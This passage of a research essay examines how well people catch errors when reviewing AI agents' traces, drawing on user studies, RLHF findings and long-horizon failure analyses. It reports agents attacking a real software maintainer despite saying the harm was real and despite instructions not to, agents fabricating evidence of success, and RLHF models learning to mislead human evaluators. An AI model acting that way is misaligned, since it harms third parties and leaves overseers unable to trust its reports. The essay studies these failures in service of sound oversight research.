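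One argument for keeping people in the loop is that they know things the agent cannot. Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, makes this argument about long-lived software, where much of the important knowledge consists of unspoken assumptions, customers' expectations and the memory of past failures. Osmani wants agents to do the work while people set the constraints, sample the output and decide whether the evidence justifies a release. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, adds that people who approve an agent's actions need context that is independent of the agent's own account of what it plans to do.

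The argument works best for intent and permission. A user's wishes and an owner's consent originate with those people, so the agent depends on them for these facts. The argument works less well for the state of the world. An agent or a separate program that can log in to the bank can read the same balance as a person. When people know more, it is often because nobody gave the agent access. An automatic comparison with the bank statement can be as good an external check as a person reading it.

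Some facts reach the reviewer too late to prevent harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one of the four break-ins described in the previous section to January 2026. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company identified it only in August. By then Anthropic could notify those affected but could not prevent the break-in. If an action can't be undone, the reviewer has to decide whether to allow it beforehand, when they know no more about the outcome than the agent does.

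Other facts, such as what an agent believed, may be impossible to observe. UK AISI could not be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In the Institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often described the maintainer as simulated, for bad reasons. It treated a settings file for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use such tools have the same file. When the researchers asked it directly, it often said that the attack would harm real people. They could compare its statements with its actions, but they had no separate record of what it believed.

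Sometimes only a few experts can judge the work, and they have little time. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes a customer with 150 program modules in COBOL, an old programming language. An agent took five minutes to write more than 2,500 words of documentation for one of the simpler modules. The customer's experts read the first 10 to 20 lines and said it looked good. Checking it all would have taken hours. The article advises giving experts a list of the business rules the agent extracted and having them confirm or correct each one. This produces a usable result for the same effort, but if the agent wrote the list, the experts may not notice a rule it left out. The article separately recommends a script that checks whether the documentation covers the whole codebase, which should catch some of these gaps.

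Reviewers can also be wrong about facts they think they know, like the operators in the Anthropic incidents who believed their test machines were offline. In another case Anthropic describes, automated monitors correctly flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives. Some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Even when a person has the missing fact, telling the agent may not be enough, as Anthropic's replays showed. Järviniemi and colleagues got a similar result when they replayed the UK attack in simulation from just before the agent submitted the code. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that the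 attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added a section telling it not to. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, possibly in part because it more often suspected a test.

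The code could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval, so the maintainer could keep it out by refusing, without having to persuade the agent.

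## Do people find the errors when they read a trace?

The maintainer in the UK case could refuse the harmful code only after somebody recognised it as harmful. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how well people spot errors in a web agent's everyday work. The pizza order came from the first of their three studies, each with twelve participants who worked at a large technology company and had some experience of agents.

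All three studies used Magentic-UI or a display built from its traces. Magentic-UI gives reviewers a text log, the live browser, a summary of each group of actions, and a series of screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

### The price of an aquarium pass

Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once and could step in at any point or start again. The results were still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at a recipe search and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

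The aquarium task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits a year. The sum is simple:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes for the family)

The prices were harder to determine. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. The formula multiplies the day's tickets by four, so an estimate $5 too high adds $20 to the saving. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price.

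Two people caught the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent's choice seems to have depended on the website's layout. It consistently left the family as non-residents on the aquarium's site, which has a tick box for residents, but consistently assumed they were residents on the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page.

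The ten failures occurred even though the grading was generous, accepting the agent's default assumptions unless the participant had asked for something else. But the figures measure how the person and the agent performed together. Some participants noticed a problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it, so the figures don't show how often people detect errors. The second and third studies measured detection more directly.

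### Three ways to summarise a trace

In the second study, participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the answer was correct, or said they had too little information to tell. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand, and the full trace was always available next to them. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick for each requirement completed.

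| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 542 seconds |

The study can't show that checklists work better than flowcharts, because each display had its own tasks. Only two tasks per display had wrong answers, and the flowchart may have had the harder ones. The grading also differed. "Too little information" counted as a correct reply for both wrong answers in the citation display, but for only one of the two in each of the other displays.

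The sample was also small. If all 23 judgments were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from about 45% to 81% for the specification. But each participant judged two wrong answers per display, so the judgments weren't independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger. Still, the study shows that experienced users with the whole trace and plenty of time can accept many wrong answers.

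### Faster and more confident, but about as accurate

The third study made a fairer comparison. The researchers built an interface that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant lines of the trace, the screenshots and the websites. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The tasks rotated between the two interfaces. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

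Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that both extra correct judgments were about right answers. Participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages in units of the spread of the data:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

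Here M_new and M_old are the averages with the new and the ordinary interface, s is the standard deviation, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. Among participants who had accepted a wrong answer, confidence averaged 3.64 with the ordinary interface and 4.82 with the new one, on a scale from 1 to 7. With s at about 1.34 and J at about 0.96, g is 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

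| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

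The study does not establish whether the interface helps people judge answers, because the interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. People may find errors faster with it, but that interval includes zero. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. That result is based on 22 judgments by at most twelve people, the calculation treats those judgments as independent, and the effect is the largest of several the researchers looked at.

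Another experiment found much the same pattern, which makes it more believable. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a display that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. Fourteen people judged eight answers each, half with the display and half with ordinary source links. Both versions included the step-by-step trace. With the display, participants who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average instead of 168, and confidence across all trials rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Both differences were statistically significant. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but that difference was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with the display and 17 of 28 without it.

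The display also changed how people checked. With ordinary links, participants often opened their own browser and repeated the agent's search. Only 2 of their 42 successful checks stayed inside the interface, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. HANSEL's pages are live, so a user can correct the agent's search there, but the agent chose which pages to visit. Some participants accepted the answer after confirming only that the agent had taken the expected steps. Better displays may therefore save time partly by replacing an independent search with a review of the agent's search, although accuracy didn't suffer in this experiment.

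Many participants in the third Microsoft study also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life, so detection rates at home or at work could well be lower than in the laboratory, at least for tasks that don't matter much.

### Why wrong answers look right

Six participants in the second Microsoft study said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, so reasonable-looking plans are nearly as common among wrong answers as among right ones (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

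Summaries add to the problem because they show the agent's plan but leave out how the agent carried it out. A flowchart can put an agent's search for reviews of six hiking trails into a single box, and the box looks the same whether or not the agent read the reviews properly. The specification display had a similar weakness, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace presented it as met, even if the agent had not met it. Anyone who relied on the ticks was therefore relying on the agent's account, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed to the extra confidence. But participants also struggled when a display separated the result from the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

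People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed errors elsewhere. A trace doesn't show a better source that the agent never opened. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong", and had to trust that the search was complete. A display can make some omissions visible. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from its own "domain knowledge". HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for that answer, which should alert a reviewer.

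Sometimes it isn't clear whether the agent has made an error. One participant asked for every tuna appetiser on a website, saw that the agent had returned five of the six, and decided this was "probably good enough". Others changed the format they wanted after seeing a first result. The second and third Microsoft studies avoided this difficulty by using questions with one agreed answer, so they provide little evidence about tasks where success depends on what the user wants.

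### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

People might do better if they could test the agent's work instead of reading about it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two others, with a comment explaining the problem, and contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch in the remaining two. Participants could read, edit and run the code, and had been warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

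Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect survived, the participant's confidence that the code met every requirement was 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the code had to add up a club member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example reveals nothing, and neither does a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund exposes the defect at once, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards such a test:

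| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. Most people made an effort, and the most common reason they missed defects was that their checks were too generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In five tasks, the output on the screen revealed the defect, but the participant misread it. So although running the code is a good external check, being able to do it didn't help people who hadn't worked out what to test.

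Programming skill seems to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but this doesn't prove that slower review works better, since repairing a defect also takes time.

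People improved with feedback, fixing 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They did about as much checking as before, but more of it led them to the defect. Some of the gain may come from practice. A visible failure may also sharpen attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though that last figure comes from just six people.

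The 39% figure depends on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task and 8% in another. All the tasks were short, and participants had nothing to lose. One said they "felt low stakes" and would have checked more in a serious task.

### Approving plans, and what happens in real projects

There is little evidence on whether reviewing plans before the agent starts works as a general safeguard, and it is not encouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju), in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

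People can also miss an agent's actions when they watch it work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents found that the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they could correct them. Reducing the number of problematic actions is still useful because it leaves users with fewer to correct.

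Results from real software projects are more favourable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the code changes that introduced them. Changes by agents were generally no more likely than changes by people to introduce a bug, and the agents' rate fell over time. Reviewers may also be more careful with agents' work. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

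Neither study measured what share of the errors reviewers caught, so these results don't directly contradict the laboratory ones. A low bug rate could come from alert reviewers, but also from capable agents, good automatic tests or easy assignments. The results are still evidence against the idea that agents' code is much worse than people's code after review. Professional reviewers who know a project well and have its tests available probably do better than a participant with five minutes and an unfamiliar question.

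### What training does to the errors that remain

The errors that reviewers face may also change as developers train better agents. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about agents that do AI safety research, assuming the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Such research includes tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train agents on human approval of this work, they reward work that looks correct. Training then removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they overlook, so the remaining errors are concentrated where human review is weakest.

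A small example shows what this selection does and doesn't imply. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20. Suppose also that training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. If n is the number of errors of one kind and c the share that reviewers catch, the number left after training is

n × (1 − c).

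That leaves 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones. Equally skilled reviewers will now catch 9 of the obvious errors and 16 of the subtle ones, or 28% of the total, down from 55%. The number of errors they miss has fallen from 90 to 65, even though review looks much less effective.

Selection alone therefore makes the surviving errors harder to find but not more numerous. Matters get worse overall only if something else changes too. Training might teach agents to present mistakes more convincingly, so that reviewers accept errors they would previously have caught. People might also respond to the cleaner output by reviewing less or handing over harder work. Bowkis and colleagues allow for the first possibility, since they expect that continued training could make errors increasingly hard to spot. They add that agents may make mistakes unlike any a person would make, and may produce so much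 research that reviewers have to hurry.

The best-known evidence that training can make errors more convincing comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one model learns to imitate human ratings and another learns to produce output that the first rates highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used RLHF to train two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted incorrect output more often. On the story questions, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the rating model and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programs, the rate rose by 18 percentage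 points.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination published in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the set-up. The rating model was never given the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good, not for being correct. The model in training was given so little of the story that it lacked the information to answer in roughly 86% to 88% of the examples. With a newer model and some smaller fixes, training no longer raised the rating while lowering accuracy, though the model still learned little. When both models were also given the full story, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The re-examination repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing people would find the retrained model's remaining errors.

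Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that real people with little time can't check a long text either, so a judge without the story is realistic. Both sides have a point. A rating model without the story is in much the same position as a reviewer who has only the agent's account, so the model being trained could gain approval only by sounding right. With the story, the rating model is more like a reviewer who can look things up, and the model being trained gained approval by being right.

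This is also the strongest reply to the selection argument. When reviewers can find out the truth with reasonable effort, an agent earns approval most dependably by doing correct work, so training on approval improves the work. *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) offers a related reason for optimism: much AI safety research looks like ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Errors that human reviewers miss may also still be detectable. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings of a reviewer based on Claude Opus 5 covered 64% of the bugs that people had found only after the code was merged. They covered 80% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, so the missed ones do seem to have been somewhat harder to find.

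Bowkis and colleagues accept that mistakes in science are usually corrected because later experiments expose them. But they worry about questions where the correction would come too late, such as whether a new and more powerful AI system is safe to deploy. Reviewers can't directly test whether the system is safe beforehand, and if they wrongly approve it, the first clear evidence of their error may be the harm it causes.

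## Why does review get harder as traces grow longer?

Participants in those experiments could judge most runs within minutes, but many agents now work for hours. The simplest model of what length does treats each step as a separate gamble. If an agent makes an error at any given step with probability p, the chance that a run of n steps contains no error is

P(no error) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 1%, that comes to about 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s:

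H = ln(s) / ln(1 − p).

For a success rate of s = 50%, an agent can run for about 69 steps if its error rate per step is 1%, and about 693 if it is 0.1%. Small gains in reliability can therefore allow much longer runs.

Review compounds in the same way. Suppose a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, however long the trace is, and gets each of them fixed. The chance that no error remains is then

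P(no error left) = (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

With p still at 1%, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors leaves 61% of 500-step runs and 37% of 1,000-step runs free of errors. Most participants in the last section caught far fewer than 90%. If runs become ten times as long, the reviewer's miss rate has to fall to a tenth of its previous value to keep the same share of runs free of errors.

### What the simple model gets wrong

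Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration. It assumes that every step has the same risk of error, that an error at one step does not affect the next, and that a single error ruins the run, none of which is true of real agents.

Agents correct some of their errors, and other errors never affect the result. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 610 successful runs of coding agents and found that in 71% of them the agent had recovered from at least one error. If an agent has a chance p of making an error at each step, leaves a share u of its errors uncorrected, and a share m of those affect the result, the chance of a sound result after n steps is (1 − pum)ⁿ. With p at 1% and u and m both at one half, a 500-step run has a 29% chance of a sound result, compared with 0.7% if every error stayed uncorrected and affected the result.

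Errors also cluster, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are so easy that it never errs, and on the other half it errs in 2% of steps. Its average error rate is still 1%, but about 50% of its 500-step runs are perfect. The simple formula can therefore greatly underestimate the share of long runs that are free of errors.

The formula is more accurate when nobody can notice an error. In the guessing game of *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), the questioner can't tell when an answer is wrong, so every later round is wasted. Claude Opus 5 gave wrong answers in 3.3% to 20.8% of rounds, and gave at least one in five of the eight games with 16 abstracts. Halving a set of 16 until one is left takes four rounds. At an error rate of 20.8%, the formula predicts a wrong answer in 61% of four-round games, close to the observed five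 in eight. Five other models made no such errors in 40 games of that size, so the result is better evidence of how errors compound than of how current models perform in general.

Dependence between steps is a bigger problem for reviewers than the number of errors. In real traces, an error may not become visible until many steps later, or no step may look wrong at all. The simple model leaves this out because it assumes each error appears at its own step, where a careful reader could see it.

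### A false premise at step 12

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest supplier for 200 office chairs. Here are five steps from its trace:

| Step | What the agent does | Does it follow from what came just before? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Opens supplier A's price list, which gives €90 a chair and has "prices exclude tax" in the footer, and notes "A costs €90" | Yes, the list shows €90 |
| 13 | Enters €90 in a table under "cost per chair" | Yes |
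| 480 | Opens supplier B's page, which gives €100 a chair including tax, and enters €100 | Yes |
| 481 | Concludes that A is €10 cheaper | Yes |
| 482 | Drafts an order for 200 chairs from A, "saving €2,000" | Yes |

With tax at 20%, A's chairs cost €108 each, so the order costs €1,600 more than the same order from B. The false premise is that €90 is the full cost. Each later step is sensible given the one before it, so a reviewer who checks steps one at a time will approve them all.

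To find the error, the reviewer has to remember the footer from step 12 when they reach step 480. Nothing at step 12 shows that the footer will matter, since B's prices might exclude tax too. By step 480, the reviewer has read hundreds of other details that might also have mattered.

This burden grows faster than the trace. A trace of n steps contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps that could conflict, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 steps and 499,500 for 1,000. Most pairs are obviously unrelated, and nobody compares them all, so reviewers rely on memory or on a guess about which pairs matter.

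Checking the result against the world doesn't get harder in this way. Asking both suppliers for a total price including tax would expose the error in a few minutes, whether the agent had taken 50 steps or 5,000. The reviewer would still have to think to ask, and a result can be right by luck, as with the fruit flies.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a general pattern in which an agent reuses an early mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, as if it were correct, and ends with work that is internally consistent but wrong. In a real example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project's repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message, "not a git repository",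 came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work. A single command to print the current folder would have revealed the problem at step 3.

Unverified assumptions of this kind were the most common cause of failure in that study, making up 30.7% of the errors that decided a run's outcome.

### Where errors begin and how far they travel

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each of 1,184 failed runs: the step with the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. A reviewer who waits for a visible sign will therefore typically step in too late to save the run.

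Reviewers have even less time to step in than those figures suggest. The median gap within a run between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten. The point of no return describes only what happened in these runs, and the agents might have recovered with help. In 26% of the failed runs the agent fabricated evidence of success, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point of no return. The end of a failed trace may therefore be its least reliable part, and it is also the part a hurried reviewer is most likely to read.

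These labels are fairly reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted them, but two people then read every failed run in full and decided each label independently before settling their disagreements. Their agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The agents ran on models from 2025, so agents on newer models may well fail less often or at different points.

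Reading the trace as the agent works doesn't fully solve the problem, because the evidence against a decision may not exist yet. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how well AI models judge a choice midway through a long task. The models did worse when the consequences of the choice were further off, and more reasoning didn't help. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed its accuracy by −0.2 percentage points. A person reviewing at the same point would presumably know more about some tasks, but would also lack the later evidence.

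*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the November 2026 study by Wang, Wen and colleagues that found unused evidence in most failed runs, also measured the gap between an error and the visible failure. In the 88 runs from its main source, a public collection called Who&When, the median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a further 67% of the run later. The median gap was 5.5 steps and the longest was 126.

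The error falls early partly because the study recorded the earliest one whose consequences reached the failure, and the earliest of several errors will usually fall early. If a run contains four errors at random points, the first comes a fifth of the way through on average. So the 18% doesn't show that early steps are riskier. The distance between the error and the visible failure matters more to a reviewer, because that is how far back they have to search.

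That distance seems to grow with the length of the run. In one group of runs, the median length was 9 steps and errors travelled 5 steps. In another, the median length was 33 steps and errors travelled 18, so in both groups errors travelled a little over half the length of a typical run. But the groups came from different agent systems, and even the longer runs were short by current standards, so the same proportion may not hold for a run of 1,000 steps.

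The AI annotator in this study was Claude, with a separate instance for each trace, and Wang, Wen and colleagues do not report having people check its labels. They did compare its labels with existing human labels for the Who&When runs. Claude chose the same step as the human label in 45% of runs and came within one step in 59%. The two kinds of label differ slightly in meaning, since the human one marks the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Agreement within one step was 66% in the shorter runs and 45% in the longer ones, as one would expect if errors are harder to locate in longer traces.

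### Forty-five minutes a trace

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, June 2026) may contain the most thorough human reading of agent traces so far. Deep-research agents answer difficult questions by searching the web, opening sources and combining what they find. The researchers collected 2,790 traces by giving 465 questions to agents built from three models and two software frameworks. They divided each trace into spans, passages in which the agent pursues one small aim such as a search or a calculation.

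Two AI models from different families then flagged possible errors in each trace. Two human experts from a pool of seven checked these against the full trace, rejected or revised them where needed, and added errors the models had missed. A span counted as an error if it introduced, relied on or finalised a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent later corrected didn't count.

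Each of the seven experts spent over 300 hours reviewing the traces, or about 45 minutes of expert time per trace, after two AI models had suggested where to look for errors. Starting from these suggestions may have led the experts to overlook errors that both models missed.

The experts found at least one error in 97.3% of the failed runs and in 36.9% of the successful ones. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the work behind it was sound. But even in failed runs, only 17.4% of spans were errors. A reader has to find them among much more ordinary work, some of which looks bad but is harmless, such as a search that leads nowhere.

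The risk also varied with what the agent was doing, so no single value of p describes such a trace. Errors appeared in 2.9% of the spans in which the agent searched for material, 60.5% of those in which it chose between candidates, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. A reviewer with little time would do well to read the decisions first, but the evidence that a decision was wrong may be in one of the many search spans.

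In failed runs, the first error tended to fall either very early or very late. In one run with an early error, the agent had to identify a snooker match from clues that included the year the loser turned professional. In the first span, it settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the clues, and in the third it called this a strong candidate. It then spent three spans researching the referee, a reasonable step, but for the wrong match. In the seventh span, it matched the clue about the loser to the year Zhao Xintong turned professional, although Zhao had won, and it repeated the mistake in its answer in the eighth.

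Anyone who remembers who won can easily see the contradiction in the seventh span. Most of the general-purpose AI reviewers the researchers tested flagged that span but missed the premature choice in the first span. Correcting only the seventh span would leave the agent searching for better evidence about the wrong match.

Wang, Feng and colleagues built a test of 1,000 cases from the annotated traces. Their best AI system identified the first error in 24.1% of them, and in 12% of the 400 harder cases, which had longer traces or subtler errors. The test includes only errors that can be established from evidence inside the trace, so the pizza order with the missing item wouldn't qualify if nothing in the trace contradicted the log.

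### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's own mistakes may also make it less reliable, which is another reason to doubt that its error rate is constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list that assigns numbers to many common words. Each turn, it looks up the number for a given word and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

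The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly, even when the earlier total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly accurate when a long record was correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that models trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

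Qwen3 models that write a chain of thought before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Agents might not have the same protection, because they usually have to build on their earlier work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though they note that such judgments are subjective.

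Some of the finding seems to hold for newer models, in a weaker form. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) gave models clues about a video one at a time and measured how often they repeated their previous answer after a new clue ruled it out. Fourteen openly available models did so 29% to 65% of the time. Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, did so 14.7% to 29.4% of the time. The Mythos 5 replays described earlier also support this, since the model became less likely to acknowledge that its targets might be real as its record of treating them as simulated grew.

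In the grid experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, however, hiding an error from the agent made it perform worse, so visible errors are not always harmful. The agent could apparently use the visible mistake to work out what remained to be done. None of these newer studies repeats the word-and-number task, and they measure somewhat different things. The safest conclusion seems to be that current reasoning models no longer make random slips just because earlier slips are in view, but still hold on to some of their own mistaken conclusions.

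If errors lead to more errors, a reviewer who finds the first error in a trace has reason to reread everything the agent built on it. Under the simple model, finding that error would not change the estimated chance of errors in the other steps.

### Five and a half hours of reading

At 20 seconds a step, a trace of 1,000 steps takes about five and a half hours to read. Twenty seconds may be enough for a short command and its output, but not for opening a source or repeating a calculation. The deep-research experts needed far longer. If their traces averaged 12 spans, as those in the test set did, they spent nearly four minutes on each span, although a span can contain several steps.

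Wang, Wen and colleagues left out seven traces that exceeded 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than two hours for ordinary prose of that length, and traces are full of code and error messages.

Runs of this length are no longer unusual. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) reports timings from a night in which agents built 11 features for a phone app over 14.6 hours. The model was working for 26% of that time and the rest was mostly spent waiting for tests and other tools, so running time overstates how much there is to read. Even so, the agents produced 34 transcripts, and Blahunka had another agent analyse them.

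Other set-ups have no natural end. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a computer that starts an agent five times a day to work on eight software projects, with one person reviewing and merging the results. According to Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI desarrolla una IA que trabaja sola durante días enteros*, OpenAI was testing a mode in August that lets Codex work unsupervised for days. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely over many sessions. (The time horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measure something else, namely how long the tasks that agents can complete would take a person.)

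The total reading time in hours is

agents × steps per agent × seconds per step / 3,600.

If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each step, four agents that each take 1,000 steps a day produce about 22 hours of reading, nearly three working days for one person. Faster agents make this worse, because they take more steps per hour while the reviewer's reading speed stays the same. Most people who run agents this way therefore skim the trace, read a summary or look only at the finished work.

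### What the shortcuts leave out

A reviewer who has one hour for the 1,000-step trace can read 180 steps at the same pace. If they pick steps at random, they have an 18% chance of reading any particular one. Checking the chair order requires reading two steps, the footer at step 12 and B's price at step 480, and the chance of reading both is about 3%. In practice, people look for error messages, changes of plan and the final result instead of picking steps at random. This works for errors that show up in those places, but the website in the wrong folder produced no error message between step 2 and step 23.

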